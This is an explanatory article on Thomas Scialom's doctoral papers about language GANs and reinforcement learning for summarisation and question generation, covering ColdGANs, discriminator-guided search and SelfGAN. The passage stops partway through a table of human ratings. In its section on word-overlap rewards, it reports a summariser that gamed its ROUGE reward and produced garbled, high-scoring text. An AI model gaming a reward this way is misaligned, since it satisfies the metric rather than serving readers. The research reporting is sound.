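# Thomas Scialom's doctoral research on language GANs and reinforcement learning for text generation

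## The problem these papers set out to solve

Text generation is the branch of natural language processing in which programs write text, such as translations, summaries, or questions about a passage. In 2020 and 2021, Thomas Scialom, then a doctoral student in Paris, published three papers on one way of improving these programs. Each paper pairs a generator, a model that writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with a discriminator, a classifier that outputs the probability that a human wrote a given text. The pairing comes from generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which had worked well for images but rather badly for language.

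Scialom told the podcast Latent Space in 2024 that he had been a quantitative trader for five years when AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, made him want to understand the technology behind it. He took a French type of doctorate shared between a company and a university, in his case reciTAL and Sorbonne Université. It began two weeks before the language model BERT came out. reciTAL offered the topic, and he calls the choice "very random". He defended his thesis, *Natural Language Generation with Reinforcement Learning*, on 6 July 2022 before a jury that included Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, who had helped to name the problem the thesis addresses.

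Scialom wrote the three papers with Paul-Alexis Dray, Sylvain Lamprier, Benjamin Piwowarski and Jacopo Staiano. All three appeared at machine-learning conferences: *Discriminative Adversarial Search for Abstractive Summarization* at ICML 2020, *ColdGANs* at NeurIPS 2020, and *To Beam Or Not To Beam* at NeurIPS 2021. The order below is by method rather than date, starting with *ColdGANs* because it is the closest to an ordinary language GAN.

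### Teacher forcing and exposure bias

A summariser is a generator that receives an article $X$ and writes a summary $Y$ of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_N$. The probability it gives to the whole summary is a product of the probabilities of the tokens, each of which depends on the article and on everything already written:

$$p_\theta(Y \mid X) = \prod_{t=1}^{N} p_\theta(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, X)$$

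Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. The standard way to set them is teacher forcing. The training program shows the generator the article and the first few tokens of a human-written summary (the reference), then adjusts $\theta$ to make the next reference token more probable. It adds that token to the prefix, whatever the generator would have chosen, and repeats the process for the next one. Over the whole text, this amounts to maximising the likelihood of the reference, so the literature also calls it maximum likelihood estimation (MLE).

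After training, the generator has no reference summary and has to continue from its own words. Suppose an article reports a storm in France, and the reference reads "The storm closed the airport in Lyon for two days," but the generator picks "London" as the seventh word. In training, that error would have increased the loss slightly, and the model would have predicted the next word from the reference text, with "Lyon" in place. After training, "London" stays in the summary. The model hasn't been trained to continue a summary that contradicts its article, and the most likely words after "airport in London" may well be about Heathrow. If it then writes a sentence about Heathrow, each new token makes further departures from the article more likely.

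Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, called this mismatch exposure bias. They also point out a problem with the obvious remedy of putting some of the model's own words into the prefix during training. If the reference is "I took a long walk" and the model has written "I took a walk", the fifth reference word is still "walk", so training pushes the model to write "walk" twice.

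Scialom's thesis treats exposure bias as the primary limitation of text generators. That may be too strong, and some of the evidence against it comes from his own work. For *ColdGANs*, Scialom and colleagues trained one discriminator on ordinary machine summaries and another on texts in which the generator always received the human prefix and supplied only the last token, so that exposure bias could play no part. The ordinary summaries were easier to detect, increasingly so as they grew longer, as one would expect if errors accumulate. But the second discriminator also did well, so something besides exposure bias must make machine text detectable.

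### Temperature and beam search

A trained generator still needs a procedure for picking tokens. At each step it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

$T$ is the temperature. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at $T = 1$, then $T = 0.5$ sharpens them to about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and $T = 2$ flattens them to about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. In *Language GANs Falling Short*, Caccia, Larochelle and colleagues (2018) printed samples from one news model at several temperatures. At $T = 2$ the sentences were ungrammatical. At 0.7 they were both good and varied, and at 0 the model produced the same sentence about a company's shares every time.

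Variety matters less when the text must be faithful to an input, as in summarising, and the usual aim is to find the single most probable text. Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step, does not always find it. Suppose a summary can open with "The" (probability 0.6) or "A" (0.4), and the best next token has probability 0.3 after "The" but 0.9 after "A". Greedy decoding picks "The" and ends up with a pair of tokens whose probability is 0.18, missing the pair that starts with "A" and has probability 0.36. Beam search reduces such errors by extending several partial texts at each step and keeping the $B$ most probable results. Typical values of $B$ run from 1, which is greedy decoding, to 5.

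The strongest summarisers of 2020 needed hand-written rules on top of beam search, such as a length penalty and a ban on using any three-word sequence twice. Scialom sees the need for such rules as a sign of a flaw in the training.

### One reference, and scores that count words

Exposure bias is only one criticism of teacher forcing. People can summarise an article well in many ways, but the dataset usually contains only one of them, and training treats every other wording as a mistake. Training also scores the text token by token, although people care about the text as a whole.

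One response is to score finished texts and train on the score. The available measures were BLEU and ROUGE, the standards in translation and summarising. Both count the word sequences that a generated text shares with a human reference. BLEU measures how much of the output appears in the reference, with a penalty for brevity, while ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference appears in the output. The storm example shows their weakness. "The storm closed the airport in London for two days" is false but contains nine of the reference's ten words, while "Bad weather halted flights from Lyon for 48 hours" is a fair summary but contains only two.

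Such a score is a crude measure, and it is worse as a training target because a model will learn to exploit whatever the score misses. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained a news summariser with ROUGE as its reward and had people rate the results from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
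| ROUGE reward only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only to maximize ROUGE got the highest ROUGE scores but the lowest ratings from readers. One of its summaries trails off into "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." That summary scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, against 41.58 for the teacher-forced model's summary of the same article. Scialom's papers cite this result as proof that rewards based on word overlap do harm. However, readers gave their highest ratings to the model trained with both ROUGE and teacher forcing, so ROUGE badly damaged the summaries when used alone but helped slightly when combined with teacher forcing.

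Scialom's first attempt at a better metric was *Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (2019), written with Lamprier, Piwowarski and Staiano. The idea is that a good summary should let a reader answer questions about the article. A program masks a name in a sentence from the article to make a fill-in-the-blank question. A question-answering model then looks for the missing name in the summary, and the score depends on whether it finds the right answer and how confident it is. The scoring needs no human-written reference summary. For the reward, the team combined these scores with ROUGE, using weights fitted to human ratings.

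The thesis reports results on 50 news articles, each rated by three people. Training with ROUGE as the only reward, alongside the teacher-forcing loss, raised ROUGE-L, a variant that looks for long shared subsequences, from 37.44 to 41.60 but lowered readability from 7.07 to 2.14. The question-answering reward left readability about the same, at 6.96, and modestly raised relevance, from 5.82 to 6.21. Scialom concedes that the question-answering metric did not track human judgement significantly better than ROUGE did, though it made a better reward. He concludes more generally that improvement is "capped due to the imperfection of the proposed measures".

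### A discriminator as a learned metric

Rewarding the model with the judgements of paid readers would remove that limit, but it would cost more than an academic budget allows. A discriminator is a cheap substitute. It is a classifier that sees human and machine summaries of the same articles and learns whatever features distinguish them, so nobody has to specify what makes a summary good.

Its training is ordinary logistic regression. With $H$ a set of articles paired with human summaries and $G$ a set of articles paired with generated ones, the discriminator $D$ maximises

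$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{(X,Y)\in H}\log D(X,Y) + \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{(X,Y)\in G}\log\bigl(1 - D(X,Y)\bigr)$$

A human text to which $D$ gives 0.9 contributes $\log 0.9$, or about −0.1. A machine text with the same 0.9 contributes $\log 0.1$, about −2.3, so confident mistakes carry a large penalty. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014), which introduced GANs, trains the generator at the same time towards the opposite goal, making texts (images in that paper) that $D$ classifies as real. As the generator improves, $D$ has to adapt by finding subtler differences, which a fixed metric such as ROUGE cannot do.

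An image generator learns directly from the discriminator's gradient, which indicates how to change each pixel to make the picture look slightly more real. A text generator cannot learn this way because selecting a definite token from the probabilities breaks the chain of derivatives between the discriminator's output and the generator's parameters. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016) explain in *SeqGAN* that a "slight change" also means little for words, since the vocabulary probably has no word that corresponds to so small a change.

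Their way round is reinforcement learning, with the generator as the agent, the next token as its action and the discriminator's output as its reward. The method is a policy gradient called REINFORCE, and it rests on one identity. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, the gradient of the expected reward is

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_\theta}[D(X,Y)] = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_\theta}\bigl[D(X,Y)\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(Y\mid X)\bigr]$$

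On the right-hand side, $D(X,Y)$ is a number that does not need to be differentiated. In practice, the generator samples a text and the discriminator scores it. The training program subtracts a baseline, such as the average reward, from this score, then makes every token of the text more probable if the result is positive and less probable if it is negative.

REINFORCE gives every token in a summary of perhaps sixty tokens the same reward, so a bad ending also penalizes a good opening. The gradient estimate also rests on one or a few samples from an enormous space. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are $10^{40}$ sequences of ten words. Ranzato and colleagues never got REINFORCE to converge from a random start in any reasonable time, which is why researchers commonly start with a teacher-forced model. Yu and colleagues estimate a reward for each partial text by completing it several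 times and averaging the discriminator's scores, but this requires generating much more text.

An accurate discriminator makes training even harder. The *ColdGANs* paper cites accuracies of around 97% at telling machine-written summaries and long articles from human ones. If nearly every sample earns a reward close to zero, the rewards hardly differ and the generator has little to learn from, a problem the literature calls sparse reward. The rare exceptions also make the gradient noisy.

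### Language GANs in early 2020

Many groups had tried denser rewards by then, and several had reported better text than teacher forcing produced. Caccia and colleagues showed that much of the reported improvement came from how people measured it. Most of the early papers measured quality and ignored diversity, so a model could score very well by repeating one good sentence. On a synthetic task with an exact quality score, where lower is better, four published language GANs had scored between 6.91 and 8.74, against 9.40 for a teacher-forced model. Caccia's team lowered a teacher-forced model's temperature to 0.4 and got 5.50 without any adversarial training.

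They then compared models over a range of temperatures, so that each could trade diversity for quality. They gave their own language GAN 300 trials to find good settings and the teacher-forced model 50. The teacher-forced model still did better across the range. They concluded that exposure bias seemed to matter less than the complications of training a GAN on text, which weakened the case for GANs as a cure for exposure bias.

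In *Training Language GANs from Scratch*, de Masson d'Autume, Rosca and colleagues (2019) trained a language GAN without any prior teacher forcing and roughly matched a teacher-forced model. The survey *Neural Language Generation* (2020) concludes that adversarial training generally hurts performance, but singles out this result. Both the result and the survey's conclusion mainly concern text generated without an input, where diversity matters a lot.

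There was less evidence on summarising. In *Generative Adversarial Network for Abstractive Text Summarization*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2017) mixed a discriminator's reward with the teacher-forcing loss. Their model scored about one ROUGE point higher than the model they started from, and its readability rating was 4.01 out of 5, up from 3.70. But only two people rated readability, on 50 articles, and the team did not test whether a lower temperature or a better search would have improved the scores as much.

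Scialom and his co-authors therefore had a discriminator that could identify machine text very reliably, but no dependable way of using its output to improve what a generator wrote. *ColdGANs* uses that output as the reward in reinforcement learning. Discriminative Adversarial Search uses it to steer the search while the generator's parameters stay fixed. SelfGAN, the method of *To Beam Or Not To Beam*, uses it to help choose the texts on which the generator trains next.

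## Using a discriminator as the training reward: ColdGANs

Most groups that tried to improve language GANs changed the reward. In *ColdGANs*, Scialom and colleagues instead changed how the generator samples text and kept the reward as crude as possible. They chose this approach because of an experiment on what discriminators learn.

### What a discriminator learns to detect

The team sampled summaries from one teacher-forced summariser at three temperatures: $T = 0$ (greedy decoding), $T = 1$ (ordinary sampling) and $T = \infty$ (random words). They trained one discriminator on each kind of summary and a fourth on all three, then tested all four on every kind of text. The table gives the average probability each discriminator assigned to a text being human-written.

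| Discriminator trained on | Human text | $T = 0$ | $T = 1$ | $T = \infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $T = 0$ | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| $T = 1$ | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| $T = \infty$ | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.08 |
| All three | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

A discriminator trained on text generated at one temperature detects machine text generated at that temperature but mostly misses text generated at others. The one trained on greedy summaries gives random words a 0.92 probability of being human, higher than it gives human text. Presumably it has learned the features of greedy text and classifies anything without them as human.

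The 0.76 figure is worrying for language GANs, which normally trained on ordinary samples. Greedy decoding and beam search aim for the generator's most probable texts, so users read those. A discriminator trained on ordinary samples scores them almost as high as human texts, so its reward hardly separates good from bad among the texts users read. If the summariser's most probable summary puts the closed airport in London, this discriminator will probably reward it anyway, and training will make the error more likely.

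Ordinary sampling also seldom produces such texts. Scialom and colleagues cite a calculation that a text sampled at $T = 1$ can be expected to include a token from the unreliable tail of the distribution within three steps, and that the chance of this happening within twenty steps is above 99.96%. One absurd word can reveal that a summary was machine-generated, so most samples may fail for reasons that have little to do with the generator's best output.

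Training the discriminator on greedy summaries while the generator samples at $T = 1$ would not help, since that discriminator gives ordinary samples 0.84. A discriminator trained on all three temperatures catches every kind of machine text, but its score for human text drops to 0.69. Scialom and colleagues instead let the discriminator specialise in the most probable texts and kept the generator's samples among those texts too. Two of the four NeurIPS reviewers singled out this analysis as insightful in their published reviews. The analysis later influenced the training of Llama 2.

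### The training procedure

The generator and the discriminator are both copies of T5-small, a pretrained Google model with 60 million parameters. Both first train on the task, the generator by teacher forcing. In the adversarial phase, the generator first samples a text at a low temperature, such as 0.2.

A second version mixes two sampling methods. With probability $\epsilon$ it uses nucleus sampling, which samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9, the third token drops out and the other two rise to 0.67 and 0.33. The rest of the time it samples by temperature alone, so that every text keeps some chance of appearing, which the correction described below requires.

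The discriminator then gives a reward of 1 if it classifies the text as human and 0 if it does not.

Cold samples contain too many probable texts, and the update has to allow for that. Write $\hat p_\theta$ for the distribution that the samples come from and $R$ for the reward. The gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim \hat p_\theta}\Bigl[w(Y)\,R(X,Y)\sum_{t=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},X)\Bigr], \qquad w(Y)=\frac{p_\theta(Y\mid X)}{\hat p_\theta(Y\mid X)}$$

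This is REINFORCE with one extra factor, the importance weight $w$. The weight reduces the effect of texts that cold sampling produces too often and increases the effect of those it produces too rarely. The formula subtracts no baseline, so a text with reward 0 changes nothing, and training only makes the accepted texts more probable.

Scialom and colleagues point out that the simpler plan of training the cold distribution as the model would achieve nothing, because dividing every score by $T$ only rescales the network's output, and learning would go on as before.

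Take the three tokens again. At $T = 0.2$ their probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.970, 0.030 and 0.0001. The weights are the old probabilities divided by the new ones, or about 0.62, 9.9 and 800. A single text with a weight of 800 could wreck the generator, so the method clips weights at $c = 5$ and adds a second term to make up for what the clipping removes:

$$\mathbb{E}_{Y\sim\hat p_\theta}\bigl[\min(c,w)\,R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\bigr] + \mathbb{E}_{Y\sim p_\theta}\Bigl[\max\Bigl(0,\frac{w-c}{w}\Bigr)R\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta\Bigr]$$

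The second term uses a fresh text sampled at $T = 1$.

After each pass through the data, the discriminator trains on human texts and new cold samples, so that it learns from the kind of text it will score. One per cent of its training examples come from a buffer of older samples. In the diagnostic experiment, the discriminator trained at $T = 1$ scored the generator's current samples at 0.23 and those from one pass earlier at 0.31. If a discriminator stops detecting old faults, the generator can return to them, and the two models may repeat the same cycle.

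### Where a gain could come from

The importance weights complicate the method's rationale. For any fixed discriminator, the weighted gradient has the same expectation as the gradient from sampling at $T = 1$, so with enough samples, cold sampling would push the generator in the same direction. Cold sampling can make a difference only by changing what the discriminator trains on, or because real training uses few samples.

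The change in the discriminator's data can't be the whole explanation. The expectation is still taken over ordinary samples, to which a discriminator trained on greedy text gives a score of 0.84. Following the gradient exactly would train the generator on the rewards that the diagnostic experiment showed to be wrong.

Scialom and colleagues expected less random sampling to reduce the variance of the gradient, but in theory the weights increase it. In the three-token example, the variance of the weights is more than 80, whereas under ordinary sampling every weight is 1. Nearly all of that variance comes from the third token, which is drawn about once in 8,000 samples. Because each update uses few samples, most updates don't include that token, so they look steady but omit part of the true gradient.

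The weights multiply over a whole text. If twenty tokens in a row had these odds, the most probable text would have a weight of about 0.00007. Cold sampling may therefore work in practice because it is biased and trains the generator on its own most probable texts, in very small steps.

Lamprier, Scialom and colleagues later wrote in *Generative Cooperative Networks for Natural Language Generation* (2022) that ColdGANs is still very unstable without a carefully designed schedule for the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. On question generation, where teacher forcing scored 16.5 BLEU, GANs trained with such a schedule scored 16.2 with ordinary sampling and 16.9 with a nucleus mixture. Without the schedule, the scores fell to 9.4 and 9.5. The schedule therefore made a much larger difference in this experiment than the sampling method did.

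The discriminators in that experiment trained on ordinary samples even when the generator was learning from nucleus samples. Based on the diagnostic experiment, this mismatch should have made the rewards unreliable, but the nucleus version scored 16.9, the same score Lamprier and colleagues list for ColdGANs. Although the methods differ in other ways, matching the two sets of samples may matter less than it first appeared.

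### Scores on questions and summaries

Scialom and colleagues tested models on two tasks that start from an input text: summarising news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and writing a question about a Wikipedia passage, given the answer. The table shows their results for T5-small, with greedy decoding for every model. BLEU-4 counts the sequences of up to four words that the output shares with a reference text.

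| Training | Questions, BLEU-4 | Summaries, BLEU-4 | Summaries, ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 19.65 | 15.94 | 42.34 |
| Ordinary GAN, $T = 1$ | 18.84 | 13.23 | 38.98 |
| ColdGAN, $T = 0.2$ | 20.23 | 16.04 | 42.58 |
| 10% nucleus, rest $T = 1$ | 18.97 | 14.04 | 39.05 |
| 90% nucleus, rest $T = 1$ | 20.85 | 16.21 | 42.31 |
| 90% nucleus, rest $T = 0.2$ | 20.55 | 16.86 | 42.54 |
| The same without replay | 20.52 | 16.72 | 42.34 |
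| The same without clipping | 20.14 | 16.72 | 42.23 |

The clearest result is that ordinary sampling hurts performance and cautious sampling removes the harm. When the share of nucleus samples rises from 10% to 90%, with the rest drawn at $T = 1$, the question-generation score rises from 18.97 to 20.85. This is good evidence that how a language GAN explores affects its performance, whatever the reason.

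The advantage over teacher forcing is much smaller. One reviewer called it "not significant", which is fair for ROUGE-1, where the gain is about 0.2 points, but less fair for BLEU-4. The 90% mixture with $T = 0.2$, which Scialom and colleagues consider their best version, gained 0.9 BLEU-4 points on both tasks, and over ten training runs its average BLEU-4 had a standard deviation below 0.09. Removing either replay or clipping has little effect, but it is enough to erase the small ROUGE-1 gain.

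The team then applied the same settings, without retuning, to BART, a stronger pretrained model with 400 million parameters. Its BLEU-4 score on question generation rose from 22.68 to 23.05, just above the best earlier system in their comparison, which scored 22.78. On summarisation, its ROUGE-L score rose from 40.90 to 41.12. The team reported both results as a new state of the art, although PEGASUS had already scored 41.11 on summarisation.

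### Text without an input

Scialom's team compared the finished models on news sentences generated without an input, using a range of temperatures as Caccia and colleagues had done. The team measured quality by BLEU and diversity by self-BLEU, which compares a model's samples with one another.

The ordinary GAN was worse than teacher forcing along the whole curve. A version that drew a new training temperature between 0 and 1 for each text did better, but was still worse than teacher forcing. The versions trained at $T = 0.3$ and with the nucleus mixture beat teacher forcing along the whole curve. This result is the strongest support for the method, because lowering the temperature of a teacher-forced model does not reproduce it.

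One reviewer objected that the same graph compared T5, pretrained on a great deal of outside text, with older GANs that had no pretraining. Scialom's team had already warned against that comparison and compared each GAN with its own teacher-forced starting point. In his thesis, Scialom adds a fairer comparison with T5 trained by the method of de Masson d'Autume and colleagues. This model did not beat teacher-forced T5.

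### What readers and new discriminators found

Three professional English speakers rated BART's questions from 1 to 5.

| Questions by | Fluency | Relevance | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.66 | 4.31 | 4.22 |
| BART, teacher forcing | 3.80 | 4.43 | 4.11 |
| BART, ColdGAN | 4.36 | 4.45 | 4.01 |

Scialom and colleagues call the improvement in fluency over teacher forcing significant, but the tests they report compare each model only with the human questions. The claim is probably still right, since a gap of 0.14 between teacher forcing and the human questions was already significant. Answerability fell by 0.10. Rewarding a model for sounding human could well cause such a drop, though a difference that small may be due to chance.

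The sample questions in Scialom and colleagues' supplement include an example of each tendency. One passage ranks Gabon 119th on the Human Development Index. The teacher-forced model generated a question about Gabon's rank "in the Sub-Saharan category", to which 119th is the wrong answer, while the ColdGAN generated one about its rank on the index. According to another passage, New York had fewer than 500 homicides in 2007 for the first time since the figures were first published in 1963. The ColdGAN generated a question about when this happened "for the first time since 1963", which is fluent and specific but wrongly implies that it had also happened in 1963.

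The team also argued that ColdGANs reduce exposure bias, because their advantage on questions grew with the length of the reference, but the evidence is weak. A reviewer noticed in the team's reply that ColdGANs were already about 10% ahead when they generated a single word. Exposure bias can't explain a lead on the first word, because the model has not yet written anything that could contain errors. The reviewer suspected that the lead came from hyper-parameter tuning, and asked for a test with a new discriminator trained on the finished model's texts.

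The team came close to such a test in *To Beam Or Not To Beam* (2021), where they retrained T5-small with both ColdGAN and teacher forcing and used beam search. The discriminator from the start of adversarial training classified 25.1% of ColdGAN's questions as human, against 15.2% for teacher forcing. A second discriminator, which was trained further on the output of all the models but not used to train any of them, gave 17.2% and 15.0% respectively. Most of the apparent progress was therefore specific to one discriminator, much as the diagnostic experiment would predict. The gain in BLEU-4 for questions was 0.4 this time, and readers' ratings of the summaries did not differ significantly between ColdGAN and teacher forcing on any of four qualities.

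### The claim to be first

Scialom and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs were the first language GANs to compare favourably with teacher forcing. This is doubtful for summarisation, because Liu and colleagues had reported a one-point ROUGE gain in 2017. A rival method published the same year, *TextGAIL* (Wu, Li and Yu, 2020), combined pretrained models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement-learning method that limits how far each update can move the generator. People chose its story endings over those of a teacher-forced model by 60.5% to 23.4%. However, Wu and colleagues found no significant difference from teacher forcing on the news sentences that ColdGANs used, so Scialom and colleagues' claim still holds for that benchmark.

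In the end, two reviewers favored accepting the paper and two opposed it. Their main complaint was the number of settings to tune, including the mixture weight, temperature, nucleus threshold and clipping. The area chair accepted the paper, giving more weight to the difficulty of improving strong pretrained models at all, when most work on language GANs had stayed with small networks and simple tasks. Two years later, Lamprier and colleagues, including Scialom, called ColdGAN "one of the first" GANs to outperform teacher forcing.

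The ColdGAN generator had also been trained with teacher forcing before the adversarial phase. The experiments therefore support adversarial training as a finishing stage, but leave open whether it could replace teacher forcing. Ren and Li (2022) claimed that their *InitialGAN* was the first language GAN to beat teacher forcing from a random start. It doesn't use REINFORCE, because its generator produces vectors that represent words, so the discriminator's gradient can reach it directly.

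## Using a discriminator to guide the search: DAS and SelfGAN

A generator can benefit from a discriminator without learning from it. Discriminative Adversarial Search (DAS), which Scialom's team released a few months before ColdGANs, uses the discriminator only while searching for each text. SelfGAN followed a year later and builds on such searches.

### Re-ranking the beam

Beam search ranks partial texts by their log-probability under the generator. In the DAS paper, Scialom and colleagues add a second term:

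$$S(y_{1:t}) = \log p_\theta(y_{1:t}\mid X) + \alpha \log D(X, y_{1:t})$$

Here $y_{1:t}$ is the text so far and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the discriminator $D$. Suppose candidate A has a log-probability of −2.0 and a discriminator score of 0.2, while candidate B has −2.5 and 0.8. Without the discriminator, A ranks higher. The discriminator term favours B by $\alpha(\log 0.8 - \log 0.2)$, or about $1.39\alpha$, so B overtakes A once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.36.

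Because $\log D$ cannot exceed zero, the discriminator is better at ruling out candidates than at promoting them. At $\alpha = 1$, raising $D$ from 0.5 to 1 adds 0.7 to a candidate's score, while lowering it from 0.5 to 0.01 subtracts 3.9.

The generator computes probabilities for its whole vocabulary in one pass, but the discriminator has to process each candidate text separately. To save time, DAS extends each of the $B$ partial texts with every possible token but keeps only the $K$ extensions with the highest generator probabilities ($K$ was 10 in the main experiments). The discriminator scores these extensions, and the $B$ with the best combined scores go on to the next step.

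This discriminator has to classify incomplete summaries, so the team trained it on every opening of every summary, up to 140 tokens, together with the article. Its accuracy rose from 65% on the first token to 98% at 140 tokens. Part of the rise may be due to length alone, because human summaries in the dataset average 61 tokens and few reach 140. A classifier could therefore do well at that length by labeling every summary machine-generated. The low accuracy at the start matters more for the search, because the first tokens chosen affect all the later ones.

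Guided summaries differ from those the discriminator was trained on, so the team retrained it on human summaries and the new guided ones, generated summaries again, and repeated the cycle until the results stabilized. One pass through the data was enough and took about 500 minutes on a single consumer graphics card.

### DAS against UniLM

The team first tried different settings on a summariser with 110 million parameters, measuring BLEU-1, the single-word version of BLEU. Without retraining, the score rose from 27.70 with no discriminator to 28.38 at $\alpha = 1$, then fell to 24.26 at $\alpha = 5$. They explain that a heavily weighted discriminator steers the text towards sequences to which the generator assigns low probability, where none of the next ten candidates is useful.

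The table with these figures contains a mistake. Its row for $\alpha = 0.5$, supposedly at $K = 10$, is identical to the results for $K = 5$ in another table. Either someone copied the wrong row or the whole table used $K = 5$. The drop at $\alpha = 5$ is too large for the mistake to call it into question, but the mistake weakens the case for choosing $\alpha = 1$ and $K = 10$ as the best settings.

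The main test used UniLM, a Microsoft model with 345 million parameters, on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

| System | Tokens longer than human summaries | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | BLEU-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniLM | 40.37 | 43.08 | 40.34 | 34.24 |
| UniLM without hand-written rules | 45.57 | 42.98 | 40.54 | 34.46 |
| DAS | 29.75 | 42.90 | 40.05 | 35.69 |
| DAS, discriminator retrained | 16.81 | 44.05 | 40.58 | 35.94 |

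The excess length fell by more than half, without a length penalty. Repetition also fell. UniLM without its rules repeated three-word sequences 6.88 percentage points more often than people do, while retrained DAS repeated them 2.40 points more often. These improvements are real, but they mainly show that the search worked as designed, because a discriminator can easily detect length and repetition. BLEU-1 may have risen partly because the outputs were shorter, since BLEU penalises surplus words.

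The evidence for ROUGE gains is weaker. Before retraining, DAS scored slightly below UniLM on both ROUGE measures, although Scialom and colleagues write that it beat the state of the art even at that stage. After retraining, ROUGE-1 was about one point higher, while ROUGE-L was only 0.04 above UniLM without rules. The team also claimed a new ROUGE record, but PEGASUS and BART, both released in 2019, had scored about 44.2 on ROUGE-1.

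A discriminator needs far less data than a generator, which suggested that DAS could be useful on unfamiliar text. The team took a UniLM summariser trained on news and applied it to TL;DR, a collection of social media posts whose summaries are half as long as the news summaries and reuse far fewer of the original's words. They trained only the discriminator on the new material. With 1,000 examples, half of them machine-written, it could correctly classify 82.5% of texts as human or machine-written from the first token.

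Retrained DAS cut the excess length on TL;DR from 12.11 tokens to 2.72 and raised ROUGE-1 from 18.66 to 19.76. ROUGE-L fell from 15.49 to 14.92, which the team attributes to the shorter summaries. When the discriminator was not retrained, DAS did worse on ROUGE-1, ROUGE-L and BLEU-1 than UniLM without a discriminator.

The DAS paper includes no human ratings of the summaries, so it gives no direct evidence that readers would prefer them. Scialom points out in his thesis that the method is also limited because the discriminator can only choose among texts to which the generator already assigns a high probability.

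### Training on what the search finds

SelfGAN starts with a discriminator and a generator trained by teacher forcing. For each article in turn, a search guided by the discriminator produces a summary. The generator then trains on that summary by teacher forcing, as though it were the human reference, and the discriminator trains to distinguish it from the real reference. After the initial training, human summaries influence the generator only through the discriminator.

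SelfGAN uses no reward or policy gradient. Every search gives it a complete text to imitate, whereas a ColdGAN learns only from the samples that the discriminator accepts. Scialom traces the idea to Expert Iteration, a 2017 method by Anthony, Tian and Barber in which a tree search improves on a network's choices and the network learns to imitate the search.

The discriminator is essential to training. When the team replaced the guided search with plain beam search in one experiment, the generator trained on its own most probable texts and training diverged. With guided search, the generator's updates increasingly pointed in the same direction as those from human references. The size of the discriminator's updates also varied half as much as in ColdGANs.

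### Best of N and tree search

Any guided search can supply the training texts, and *To Beam Or Not To Beam* compares three. One is DAS. Another, which Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues proposed in 2020, samples $N$ complete texts and keeps the one with the highest discriminator score. This best-of-N selection applies the discriminator to finished texts, where it is most accurate. Rejection sampling in Llama 2 later used the same method with a reward model. But if all $N$ texts share a fault, the selected text will have it too.

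DAS can get stuck too, because it cannot recover once every text in the beam has started badly. The team's new decoder, Coop-MCTS, looks ahead before it commits to a token. It adapts Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind DeepMind's Go programs, using the generator to propose tokens and the discriminator to evaluate partial texts. Each node of the tree is a partial text $s$, and each branch is a possible next token $\omega$. A simulation has three steps.

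1. **Selection.** Starting from the text so far, the search moves down the tree, at each node taking the token with the highest value of

$$Q(s,\omega) + c\,p_\theta(\omega\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,\omega)}$$

$Q$ is the best discriminator score found so far along that branch, $N$ is the number of visits to each branch, and $c$ is a constant. The second term is larger for tokens that are probable but little explored. Suppose $c = 1$, "The" has probability 0.6, eight visits and a $Q$ of 0.2, and "A" has probability 0.3, one visit and a $Q$ of 0.3. Their totals are 0.40 and 0.75, so the search tries "A".

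2. **Extension.** When the search reaches a node it has not yet evaluated, the generator supplies the probable next tokens as new branches and the discriminator scores the text up to that point.

3. **Backup.** Every node on the path keeps the higher of its old $Q$ and the new score.

The search runs 50 simulations, adds the most visited token to the text, and starts again from there.

Go programs usually back up an average, but the team chose the maximum because the discriminator is more reliable on longer texts. If it classifies a long text as human, the opening of that text must be acceptable too, whereas one bad continuation does not make the opening bad. One drawback, which the team does not discuss, is that an opening that wrongly received a high score at the start keeps it even if every continuation scores badly. Only the shrinking second term in the formula then sends the search elsewhere.

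The team illustrates the search with a passage about Super Bowl 50, from which the generator had to write a question with the answer "Super Bowl". The first 16 steps build a question that begins "What was the name of the game" and later includes the words "Super Bowl", which gives the answer away. At step 17 the search starts again with "How", and by step 46 it has reached "How is called the American football game that determines the NFL champion?" The new question is ungrammatical, but it fits the answer. The search could change course because it was still running simulations. Once Coop-MCTS has added a token to the text, it cannot remove it.

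### What readers preferred

All these experiments used T5-small. Three professional English speakers rated 300 summaries from 1 to 5. Consistency means agreement with the facts in the article.

| Generator | Search | Consistency | Coherence | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | Beam search | 3.9 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 3.2 |
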